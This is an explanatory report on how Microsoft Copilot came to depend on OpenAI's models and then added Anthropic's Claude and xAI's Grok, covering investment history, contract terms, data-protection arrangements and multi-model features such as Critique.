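# Grok in Microsoft Copilot and Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI

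## How Copilot came to depend on OpenAI, 2019 to early 2025

Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. Microsoft sells it to organisations as Microsoft 365 Copilot and builds it into Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. In September 2026, some customers could begin testing it with Grok, the family of AI models from Elon Musk's company xAI, alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Windows Central's *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot*. An OpenAI model had become Microsoft's preferred model in Copilot two months earlier, so adding a third supplier does not necessarily mean that Microsoft is moving away from OpenAI, in which it had invested about $13 billion.

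OpenAI makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic makes Claude. Like xAI, both companies train large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text how to answer or continue whatever text they receive. A model by itself has no access to anyone's inbox and cannot move a picture on a slide. Copilot is the product around the model, and Microsoft insisted on the difference from the start: in its launch post Microsoft (2023) described Copilot as "more than OpenAI's ChatGPT embedded into Microsoft 365". (GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, shares the name but is a separate product.)

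### A Copilot request, step by step

Suppose an employee has a ten-page proposal open in Word and asks Copilot to cut it to two pages and add the delivery dates the client agreed to by email. The request, or prompt, goes first to the orchestrator, the software that manages each step of processing it. The orchestrator also coordinates safety checks and, according to Microsoft, logs the exchange so the employer can audit it later.

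Next, Copilot gathers material for the prompt. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists emails, files, chats, meetings, the web and anything the user attaches. Microsoft uses the term "grounding" for tying an answer to such material. In the example, Copilot looks for the client's email through Microsoft Graph, the service that gives Microsoft's apps access to an organisation's data, and adds the relevant text to the prompt. It can search only what the employee already has permission to open. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* explains that, for work inside a document, Copilot also adds a restricted command language, the Office Domain Specific Language, to the prompt so that the model's reply can lead to actions in Word or Excel.

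By now the prompt is much longer than what the employee typed. Copilot sends it to the model, which returns text. If the model runs on another company's computers, Copilot sends the prompt through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets one company's software use another's model.

According to Microsoft's training material, before the reply reaches the page Copilot searches the user's data again, runs "responsible AI" checks, reviews security, compliance and privacy, and performs "command generation", which produces the instructions that the app will carry out. The shortened proposal then appears in Word, where the employee can keep, change or discard it.

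Replacing GPT with Claude or Grok directly changes only one of these steps, the call to the model. The mailbox search, the permissions, the log and Word itself remain Microsoft's. Microsoft also controls much of the tone. Windows Central told readers not to expect the irreverence Grok is known for on X, because Microsoft's standing instructions govern the model's replies. But a different model may write better prose, misread the dates or make more errors in the command language, so a swap presumably takes a lot of testing even if it takes little rebuilding.

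A swap can also change which company handles the customer's data. A subprocessor is an outside company that handles customer data for Microsoft under Microsoft's data-protection terms. *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, a Microsoft notice from July 2026, distinguished OpenAI models that OpenAI runs from those that Microsoft runs on Azure, its cloud business. Administrators got a new switch for the models that OpenAI runs. Customers who wanted Claude at first had to accept Anthropic's separate commercial terms. Once Anthropic became a subprocessor, customers' existing Microsoft terms covered Claude. Microsoft publishes a list of its subprocessors, and customers can sign up for notice of changes.

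Users choose a model in the model picker, a menu in the Copilot pane. According to Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in Word?*, the picker in Word in 2026 offered GPT, two Claude models and Auto, which lets Copilot choose the model for each task. The small toolbar that appears beside text in Word had no picker and always used Auto. The picker in PowerPoint also defaulted to Auto.

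The default model answers when the user doesn't choose one. Microsoft (2025) made OpenAI's GPT-5 the default late that year. It has since begun to name a "preferred" model as well, without fully explaining how that differs from a default. These settings matter for judging dependence because many people never open menus like the model picker. A supplier can be listed there and its models can still answer very few requests.

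### The investments and what they bought

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of OpenAI's founding from the public announcement in December 2015, and saw that Amazon's cloud business was among the donors. GeekWire reconstructed what followed from more than 200 documents. They are an unusually candid but partial record, and many are exhibits that Elon Musk's lawyers chose for a lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

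In 2016 Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, negotiated $50 million worth of Microsoft computing over three years, and OpenAI moved its main work from Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's, Azure. The next year OpenAI wanted 10,000 more servers to train a system that could beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives judged the cost a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google. By early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was complaining that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI models.

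Microsoft returned to OpenAI out of fear of Google. In June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own models. Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

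In the joint press release, Microsoft (2019) announced that OpenAI would move its services to Azure and that Microsoft would become its "preferred partner" for selling its technology. GeekWire found firmer rights in the court filings, which gave Microsoft the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, a commercial licence to its technology and an option to invest a second billion. Microsoft had also put in 85% of the outside partners' money, which gave it an effective veto over any merger, dissolution or restructuring of OpenAI.

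In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, which it did not disclose until January 2023, when it announced a third and much larger round. It described the new round publicly only as "multibillion", but Quartz (2026) reported the sums from the trial of Musk's lawsuit: $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft targeted a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

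The 2023 agreement made Azure the exclusive cloud provider for all of OpenAI's work, including research, products and the API (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft committed to using OpenAI's models across its consumer and business products, but the announcement did not oblige it to use only those models. If the published terms are a fair guide, Microsoft was free to buy models elsewhere, and its dependence on OpenAI had other causes.

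The main one was computing power. Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft could not afford two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, and so had to divert scarce machines from its own AI teams. He called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft was leaving much of the work on its most important intellectual property, or IP, to another company and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", he said, in testimony that GeekWire followed from the courtroom. (The IP here is the models and the knowledge of how to build them.)

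Some caution is needed because Microsoft was a defendant, and stressing the risks it had run helped its case. But Nadella had voiced the same worry long before the trial. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest the $10 billion, he wrote to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on the young Microsoft for its personal computers' software, and Microsoft became the more powerful company. Nadella responded by insisting on access to the intellectual property that the partnership produced and by continuing to build up Microsoft's own knowledge.

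Microsoft announced Copilot on 16 March 2023, within two months of its investment in OpenAI that year, and a small group of customers was already testing it. The launch post named only one language model, GPT-4. Microsoft had designed Copilot so that the model was one replaceable component, but it had only one outside supplier for that component.

### Musk's place in the story

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015. The next year, Altman asked him whether he minded a move from Amazon to Microsoft, and Musk replied that he slightly preferred Microsoft. In 2017 he personally pitched the Dota 2 project to Nadella. People Matters noted in its coverage of the trial that Musk left OpenAI in 2018, but the headline of Bass's (2019) report on Microsoft's first big investment still called the lab his: *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI*.

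By 2020 Musk had become a critic of OpenAI. After learning of Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3, he wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He later told the court that Microsoft's $10 billion investment was the "tipping point" in his view of OpenAI. In 2023 he founded xAI, which makes Grok, to compete directly with OpenAI. His lawsuit accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the non-profit mission he had helped to fund, and accused Microsoft of aiding them. He sought up to $134 billion in damages. Nadella testified about the "massive dependency" in that case, four months before Microsoft added Musk's models to Copilot.

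### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, its chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had not consulted Microsoft. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

Microsoft, the largest investor, could be surprised like this because of OpenAI's structure. A non-profit governed the company, as OpenAI (2023) had restated when it announced the $10 billion round, and Microsoft had no seat on the non-profit's board. Microsoft could veto mergers and changes of structure, but evidently not the choice of chief executive.

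That same day, Nadella (2023) publicly reassured customers in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft had a long-term agreement giving it "full access to everything we need". Windows Central quoted a bolder claim from him: "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." He said he did not want any customer to worry if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow.

Microsoft's actions that weekend suggest much more anxiety. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared the paperwork for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to file as soon as the state office opened on Monday. On Sunday Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would join Microsoft with some of their colleagues. Microsoft estimated that hiring the OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI over four years. Nadella said in his deposition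 that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to a competitor would have been the worst outcome.

But by Tuesday night Altman was back as chief executive with a new board. That day Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had texted him their opinions of possible directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had served on Amazon's board, because of their ties to competitors. He testified that OpenAI could have ignored his advice. Jones (2023) reported an interview on the Monday in which Nadella had already signalled that Microsoft wanted changes in how OpenAI was governed, saying "Surprises are bad."

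Nadella's assurance about rights was consistent with the $25 billion plan. The licence protected the Copilot that customers already had. With access to GPT-4 and the machines to run it, Microsoft could probably have kept the product working whatever happened at OpenAI. The licence offered much less protection for the Copilot of two years later, which would need better models, and the people most likely to build those were threatening to resign. Microsoft had given OpenAI's researchers computing power that its own researchers could have used, and Copilot had no second outside supplier to reduce the danger.

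The crisis did not quickly end Copilot's reliance on OpenAI. In the autumn of 2024, *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works* (Sanfilippo, 2024) still described Copilot as a combination of Microsoft Graph and OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft's first major chance to change the relationship came on 27 December 2024, when OpenAI announced that it would give up the structure that capped its investors' profits. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval, because the veto Microsoft had held since investing its first billion dollars covered this kind of change. The two companies spent much of 2025 negotiating what Microsoft would receive in return. They had not yet signed final terms when Microsoft added Anthropic's models to Copilot in September 2025, with an assurance that OpenAI's latest models would continue to power it (Microsoft, 2025).

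## The new terms between Microsoft and OpenAI, October 2025 and April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their final terms on 28 October 2025 and changed many of them six months later. Outsiders know both agreements mainly from short joint statements. The press has reported some figures and older terms that the companies left out.

The "before" column in the table below draws mostly on a January 2025 statement in which Microsoft (2025) described a contract running to 2030. The other columns follow the joint statements published on 28 October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and 27 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Terms marked "reported" come from the press. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people.

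| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | 32.5%, leaving out recent funding rounds | About 27%, worth about $135 billion | "A major shareholder"; no new figure |
| OpenAI's Azure purchases | A "large" commitment; Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity | A further $250 billion; no right of first refusal | No change announced |
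| Where OpenAI may sell | API only on Azure | API only on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers; some other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud; Azure stays primary and gets them first |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | To 2030; AGI could cut off later models (reported) | To 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | To 2032; non-exclusive |
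| Microsoft's rights to research methods | No separate term announced | Until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No change announced |
| Revenue share | Each company paid the other | Continues until a panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer time | Microsoft pays nothing; OpenAI pays the same percentage through 2030, up to a cap |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board alone (reported) | OpenAI declares it; an independent panel must agree | Irrelevant to the revenue share |
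| Microsoft's own advanced models | Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI (reported) | Free to pursue AGI alone or with others; computing limits if it uses OpenAI's IP | No change announced |

### The October agreement

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft could veto the change, and The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* relayed a report that it was withholding approval because it wanted OpenAI to remove a clause about AGI. According to GeekWire, the companies signed a memorandum on 11 September 2025 that gave them 45 days to settle the final terms.

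The AGI clause dated from Microsoft's first investment in 2019, when OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause's meaning changed. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is hard to apply in a contract. The 2023 agreement reportedly defined it instead as systems that could generate the maximum profits OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

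OpenAI's board had the sole authority to declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. If it had done so, Microsoft could have kept using the models it already had, but it risked losing access to later ones. The crisis of November 2023 had exposed the same weakness.

In October OpenAI gave up most of that power. An independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and even then Microsoft would keep its rights to new models and products through 2032, so Copilot would still get new GPT models. AGI could still end the exclusivity, the revenue share and Microsoft's access to research methods. On Microsoft's (2025) investor call the next day, Nadella said the agreement created "more certainty" about IP. He added that he did not think AGI, as the contract defined it, was "ever going to be achieved anytime soon".

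Nadella also told investors that Microsoft had "roughly 10Xed" its investment. The 27% stake counts all outstanding rights to OpenAI shares as if they had already been converted, and its stated value implies that the whole company is worth about $500 billion. Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, so those rounds caused at least part of the fall.

Microsoft's balance sheet does not show the stake's $135 billion market value, because the company accounts for the stake by recording its share of OpenAI's gains and losses. According to Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing, all of its equity and other investments together stood at $33.7 billion at the end of March 2026. By then it had paid $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had promised OpenAI. Under this method, OpenAI's losses also reduce Microsoft's reported profit. On the October call,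 an analyst asked about a $4.1 billion charge connected with OpenAI, and Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said the increase came entirely from Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses.

OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services but gave no public timetable. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had given it the first chance to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. The promise made Microsoft more dependent on OpenAI as a customer. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, noted that OpenAI's commitments soon accounted for 45% of Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders.

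The most important concession for Copilot's choice of models may have been Microsoft's freedom to develop its own. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported that the old contract had barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research and limited the size of the models it could train. Contracts usually define such limits by the total number of calculations used in training. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," said Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, the division that trains Microsoft's models.

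Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) reported that Microsoft had previously agreed not to pursue AGI, while TechRepublic described a narrower ban on developing AGI with OpenAI's research. The October terms lifted the general ban and left only a limit on the computing power used for AGI work that relies on OpenAI's IP. That limit was far above what companies were then using to train leading models.

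Nine days later Suleyman announced a new team to build such systems. He called the arrangement a "best-of-both environment" because Microsoft could develop its own models and still work closely with OpenAI. He also expected Microsoft to take several years to be fully on that path, so "freed from relying on OpenAI" described what Microsoft was legally allowed to do more than a working alternative it already had.

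### Amazon's investment and the April agreement

The October terms let OpenAI buy computing from other companies but restricted how it could sell access to its models through them. That restriction became awkward in February 2026, when Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon's cloud business was to be the only outside cloud distributing OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps.

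Microsoft and OpenAI responded with a joint statement that the October terms still applied. Azure would remain the only cloud for "stateless" API requests to OpenAI's models. In a stateless request, the service carries nothing over from earlier requests, so the customer's software has to send everything the model needs each time. Stateless requests that arose from OpenAI's work with Amazon would also run on Azure. Foley wrote that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

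Two months later the companies dropped the distinction, and OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud. Suppose a bank keeps its records on Amazon's cloud and wants to use GPT through the API to summarise complaints. Under the October terms, its requests had to go to Azure, where Microsoft supplied the computing. Amazon can run the model near the bank's records under the April terms, possibly without Azure. Microsoft can still profit because OpenAI owes it a share of revenue, which the companies said in February also covered OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds.

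Azure remains OpenAI's "primary" cloud, but the companies have not defined that as a percentage. New products reach Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Foley read this odd wording to mean that Microsoft is unable or unwilling to support them. The published terms set no minimum head start, so OpenAI could apparently release a product on Azure in the morning and on Amazon that afternoon. Developers who want new models early still have some reason to use Azure, but probably a much weaker one than when no other cloud sold the API.

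Copilot can still use GPT under the new terms, because Microsoft kept its licence through 2032. The licence is now non-exclusive, so OpenAI can grant similar rights to others, including Microsoft's competitors in office software. This leaves Microsoft with less to offer that competitors cannot get.

The April terms also seem to have ended most of the AGI clause. OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the clause was dead. That phrase applies only to the revenue share, but Microsoft's licence now has a fixed end date, and the exclusivity that AGI could have ended is already gone. The companies did not say in April what happened to Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, which were due to expire in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.

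### The revenue share

Until April 2026, Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products that it resold on its cloud. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described the end of those payments as Microsoft's compensation for losing exclusivity. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026).

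The companies did not disclose the amount of the new cap. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* attributed the $38 billion figure to The Information, along with an estimate that the cap would save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. At 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after earning $190 billion in revenue. To save $97 billion as well, it would have to earn about $675 billion over the period. If OpenAI grows more slowly than that estimate assumes, Microsoft has given up less.

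PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) projected that OpenAI would reach the cap around 2028. If so, Microsoft's income from the revenue share would stop about two years before the date in the announcement. PitchBook also calculated that without the cap OpenAI could not cover its costs before its spending commitments peaked, which suggests that OpenAI badly needed this concession from Microsoft.

Microsoft did get more certainty. OpenAI's payments would have ended under the October terms if a panel found that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Under the April terms, they continue through 2030 or until OpenAI reaches the cap. On a Microsoft investor call two days after the April announcement, Hood called this predictability "a real positive for us".

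### How the companies and analysts explained the changes

Both companies publicly presented the April agreement as a simplification that gave each more flexibility. Nadella told investors that the partnership always had to be a "win-win construct". He said it had evolved as both companies grew and customers came to expect a choice of models. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, said in a post quoted in w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms* that OpenAI's products would be available "across all clouds".

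A leaked OpenAI memo from the week before suggests how much that reach mattered. It described customer demand since the Amazon deal as "frankly staggering", according to Windows Central, which contrasted the memo with the friendly tone of the announcement. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at The Futurum Group, argued that OpenAI needed to be on more than one cloud while Anthropic was expanding across several.

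Microsoft and OpenAI announced the agreement as the trial in Musk's lawsuit began. Axios observed that OpenAI was rewriting its partnership with Microsoft while defending the partnership's legal premise in court. In Axios's view, both companies were trying to address obstacles early in a fast-changing industry.

Independent analysts disagreed about how good the April deal was for Microsoft. Wes Miller of Directions on Microsoft, a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, told Foley that the deal should help distract regulators worried about lock-in. He also saw it as an admission that neither company was clearly leading any more. His colleague David Berry was more positive about Microsoft's position. He said Microsoft could choose the best models from several suppliers, while OpenAI had to make the best model to attract cloud companies. Berry considered Anthropic "arguably" the industry leader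 by then.

Berry's argument is persuasive about Copilot. Microsoft kept six more years of access to GPT and could also buy models from other companies. But it gave up the exclusive access to OpenAI's models that had brought customers to its cloud business. The October agreement was better for Microsoft overall, because it removed the worst risk to Copilot and added a very large Azure order. In April, OpenAI probably gained more, because it won wider distribution and a limit on what it owed.

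### Could Microsoft always have used other models?

No published term stopped Microsoft from putting another company's model in Copilot. The exclusivity mostly restricted OpenAI. In the January 2025 statement, OpenAI's API was exclusive to Azure, while Microsoft had the right to use OpenAI's technology "within our products like Copilot". Neither that statement nor the 2023 announcement included a promise by Microsoft to use only OpenAI's models.

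Microsoft's actions in 2025 support this reading. It added Claude models to Copilot that September, before the October agreement, as IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* recounted. In the same quarter it added Grok 4 to Foundry, its catalogue of AI models for developers. OpenAI could have given its consent in the memorandum of 11 September, which complicates the timing a little. But when the companies listed what had changed in October, they included details as small as OpenAI's consumer hardware and did not mention rival models in Copilot. OpenAI is unlikely to have given up a veto over Copilot's suppliers without either company mentioning it.

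The October terms gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI "alone or in partnership with third parties". That right concerns developing advanced AI, and Microsoft does not need it to buy a finished model from Anthropic or xAI. A confidential clause on such purchases could still exist, but there is no good evidence of one.

The old contract did restrict Microsoft's alternatives by preventing it from training the largest models itself. Any replacement for GPT at the top level had to come from outside, which meant paying a competitor when Microsoft already had the right to use GPT. Cost was therefore probably a bigger obstacle than any legal term. Habit must have played some part too, since Microsoft had built and tested Copilot with GPT from the beginning, but its effect is harder to measure.

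The April agreement ended OpenAI's exclusive tie to Microsoft, but it also gave Microsoft a stronger financial reason to use GPT in Copilot by lowering the cost of staying with OpenAI. Nadella said Microsoft's licence gives it a frontier model, one of the most capable available, "royalty free" until 2032, and that "we fully plan to exploit it". Microsoft still has to pay for the computing, and the royalty-free terms may not cover models it reaches through OpenAI's own API. A month after the agreement, Microsoft nonetheless made Claude the default in Excel and PowerPoint.

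## Claude, GPT and Microsoft's own models in Copilot, September 2025 to August 2026

Microsoft decided to pay for Claude because customers were complaining about Copilot. In the summer of 2025, they told Microsoft that the assistant had too many bugs and handled spreadsheets and slides poorly, according to The Information's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*. Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president, proposed to Nadella that the company pay Anthropic for models that would improve Copilot.

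"At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna recalled in the same article, as quoted in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models at no extra cost, and Judson Althoff, who ran Microsoft's commercial business, objected to the price. Lamanna won Nadella over with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models did better at maths in Excel and made better-looking PowerPoint slides.

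He also worried that if Microsoft's engineers assumed "model monogamy" for too long while building Copilot, they would "bake in too much dependence on that model's behaviors". Engineers who work with one model write instructions that suit its behavior and checks that catch its usual mistakes, so the longer they tune for it, the more work it takes to switch.

When Lamanna's account appeared in October 2026, he was running Office and had good reason to present the idea as a success. But the claim about quality dates back to at least September 2025, when Maginative's *Microsoft is Bringing Anthropic's Claude to Office 365 Copilot* relayed a report that Claude had outperformed GPT at Excel automation and PowerPoint design. The demonstrations were Microsoft's own, though, and a few well-chosen examples can make any model look better than it is.

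Copilot was also selling slowly. Fortune (2026) reported in May that fewer than 4.5% of the 450 million customers of Microsoft's office suite paid for Copilot features, or about 20 million people at most. With so many customers still to win, a better product could easily have been worth Anthropic's fees.

### Claude as an optional extra

Claude first became available in Copilot in September 2025, through Researcher and Copilot Studio. Researcher is an agent that works through a complicated question in many steps, searching the web and the user's emails, files and meetings, and then writes a report. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for organisations to build their own AI agents, and Microsoft later offered Grok there too.

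Before customers could use Claude in Copilot, an administrator had to allow Anthropic's models for the whole organisation. In Researcher, users also needed access to the Frontier program, Microsoft's early-access scheme for Copilot features still being tested. They could then switch between OpenAI's reasoning models and Claude Opus 4.1. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft added Claude to a drop-down menu and let builders assign different parts of an agent's job to different companies' models.

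Customers who chose Claude gave up a good deal of legal protection. Foley (2025), in *Microsoft Begins Rolling Out More Model and Agent Options for M365 Copilot*, urged them to read the fine print, because Claude ran on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's product terms and data-protection addendum did not apply there. Neither did its commitments on data location, audits, reliability and copyright. (Under the copyright commitment, Microsoft defends customers against certain lawsuits over what its AI products write.)

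If an accounting firm used Researcher with GPT to prepare a report on a client, its existing contract with Microsoft covered the client's emails and spreadsheets. Choosing Claude instead sent them to Anthropic under a contract that the firm's lawyers might never have read. Many firms would probably have refused to use Claude on those terms, even if it wrote the better report.

According to Maginative, Microsoft would pay a rival, Amazon's cloud business, for access to Claude. GPT remained the default in Copilot, and Microsoft moved customers to GPT-5 that autumn without asking administrators to do anything (Microsoft, 2025).

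### The agreement with Anthropic and Nvidia

On 18 November 2025, Microsoft, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia announced an agreement. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure, running on Nvidia chips, with an option to contract for more, up to one gigawatt. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Microsoft also promised to keep Claude available across its Copilot products, and developers gained access to Claude through Foundry.

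The agreement gave Microsoft part ownership of a supplier that was also a large cloud customer, as it had with OpenAI, but on a smaller scale. Anthropic's $30 billion cloud commitment was less than an eighth of the $250 billion OpenAI had promised three weeks earlier, and Microsoft's maximum investment was well under half of the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI. The companies did not announce a long-term technology licence like the one Microsoft had with OpenAI, so Microsoft still had to buy Claude as a service.

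The Azure purchase did not quickly bring Copilot's Claude requests onto Azure either. In June 2026, Berry (2026) wrote in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude* that customers' data still travelled from Azure to Anthropic's servers in Amazon's or Google's data centres, mostly in the United States. He thought it reasonable to expect Microsoft to offer Claude from its European data centres eventually, but saw no sign of when.

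### Claude under Microsoft's terms

Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor on 7 January 2026, so the accounting firm could use Claude under its existing Microsoft contract, including the copyright commitment.

Microsoft also turned Claude on by default for most commercial customers outside the European Union, the United Kingdom and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). Until January, Claude had been off unless an administrator enabled it.

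Claude was initially off for European customers, and those who had accepted Anthropic's old terms had to opt in again. This was mainly because Microsoft excluded Claude from the EU Data Boundary, its commitment to store and process European customers' data within Europe. Microsoft did not offer Claude in Copilot to government customers, because it did not yet have the security certification that American federal agencies require.

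Claude took months to become a normal part of Copilot, even though Anthropic had a finished model and a signed contract. According to itelio's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators, Microsoft had expected Claude to be widely available in Researcher by the end of January. On 2 February it told administrators that it needed more time for "additional validation".

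Berry advised organisations to switch Anthropic off if their own customers had any questions about where their data went. He said subprocessor status might not satisfy companies with strict obligations under European data-protection law.

Microsoft's terms did not cover every new Claude model either. In June 2026 it offered a preview of Claude Fable 5, a more powerful model, in Copilot Cowork, with a limited private preview in Excel and PowerPoint. itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)* reproduces the notice of the preview. Anthropic required customers to let it retain their data, and its own terms applied, so Microsoft left the model off unless an administrator enabled it. Customers who wanted Anthropic's strongest model had to decide whether to accept Anthropic's terms, much as they had in September 2025.

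### Features that needed Claude

In March 2026 Microsoft extended Claude to Copilot Chat, the general chat window, and announced Copilot Cowork, which it built with Anthropic. Technology Record's *Microsoft adds AI agents powered by Anthropic to Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes Cowork as a way to manage long, multi-step projects. A user might ask it to prepare for a client meeting, and it would find the relevant emails, draft a briefing and make the slides.

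Cowork used Claude as its model at launch, and Anthropic also supplied much of the software around the model. IDM reported that Cowork used the same harness as Anthropic's own product, Claude Cowork. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, carries out the actions it selects and returns the results for use in its next step.

Microsoft had brought in Anthropic partly to avoid relying on one company, but by June two of its features relied on Anthropic alone. Cowork and the AI tools in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared documents, used Claude by default and offered no choice of model. Berry warned that neither would work if an organisation disabled Anthropic.

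Researcher began to use both companies' models on the same task on 30 March, when Microsoft introduced Critique. GPT gathers material and drafts a report, and Claude then reviews it. According to Microsoft, Claude's review improves the report's structure and completeness, and the process is meant to favour reputable sources and support important statements with clear citations. Critique ran automatically when an organisation had enabled Anthropic.

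A model that has missed a source or made a weak assumption may well repeat the mistake when it checks its own work. A model from another company, with different training, is more likely to detect it, although two models can still share errors learned from similar text.

Model Council, introduced at the same time, leaves the comparison to the user. Researcher sends one question to a GPT agent and a Claude agent simultaneously, keeps both complete reports and adds a summary comparing them. Microsoft limited Model Council to the Frontier program. If an analyst asks about the heat pump market and the reports give different growth rates, the analyst knows which number to check. Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because both agents may have relied on the same web page.

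Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks in 10 fields that measures accuracy, completeness and objectivity. Microsoft's post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than a research tool from the AI search company Perplexity that used Claude Opus 4.6. The Perplexity tool was the best system in the paper that introduced DRACO. The post also gives the lead as 13.88%, which implies scores of roughly 57 and 50.

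The standard error of the difference was 1.9 points, so the true advantage is probably between about 3 and 11 points. The lead is real, but it does not show how much Claude's review contributed, because Researcher and Perplexity's tool also differ in their search systems, instructions and number of steps. A fairer test would compare Critique with a version of Researcher that uses GPT for both the draft and the review, with the same amount of computing.

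Microsoft nonetheless presented the result as evidence for combining models, writing in *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* that Critique significantly outperformed "single-model approaches". Its product roadmap still listed the feature as "in development" in early August (*Critique in Researcher*, 2026). Critique also costs more than a single draft because Microsoft has to run a second model over every report and pay Anthropic for it.

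### What "default" meant in May 2026

In April and May 2026, PowerPoint gained a model picker that let users choose between GPT and Claude, according to Microsoft's *Choose your AI model when editing presentations in PowerPoint* (2026). Word followed in the second half of May. Users there could choose Claude or OpenAI's models, but in Europe an administrator had to enable Claude first, according to Microsoft's *Anthropic models available when editing Word documents* (2026).

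IDM reported that Claude also became the default model in Excel and PowerPoint in May. Microsoft's own notice, which concerned customers in the EU, EFTA and the UK, is less clear. Microsoft announced that from 4 May Anthropic's models would be "available by default", in the words of itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. That could mean only that the administrator's switch was on by default, not that Claude answered whenever a user chose no model.

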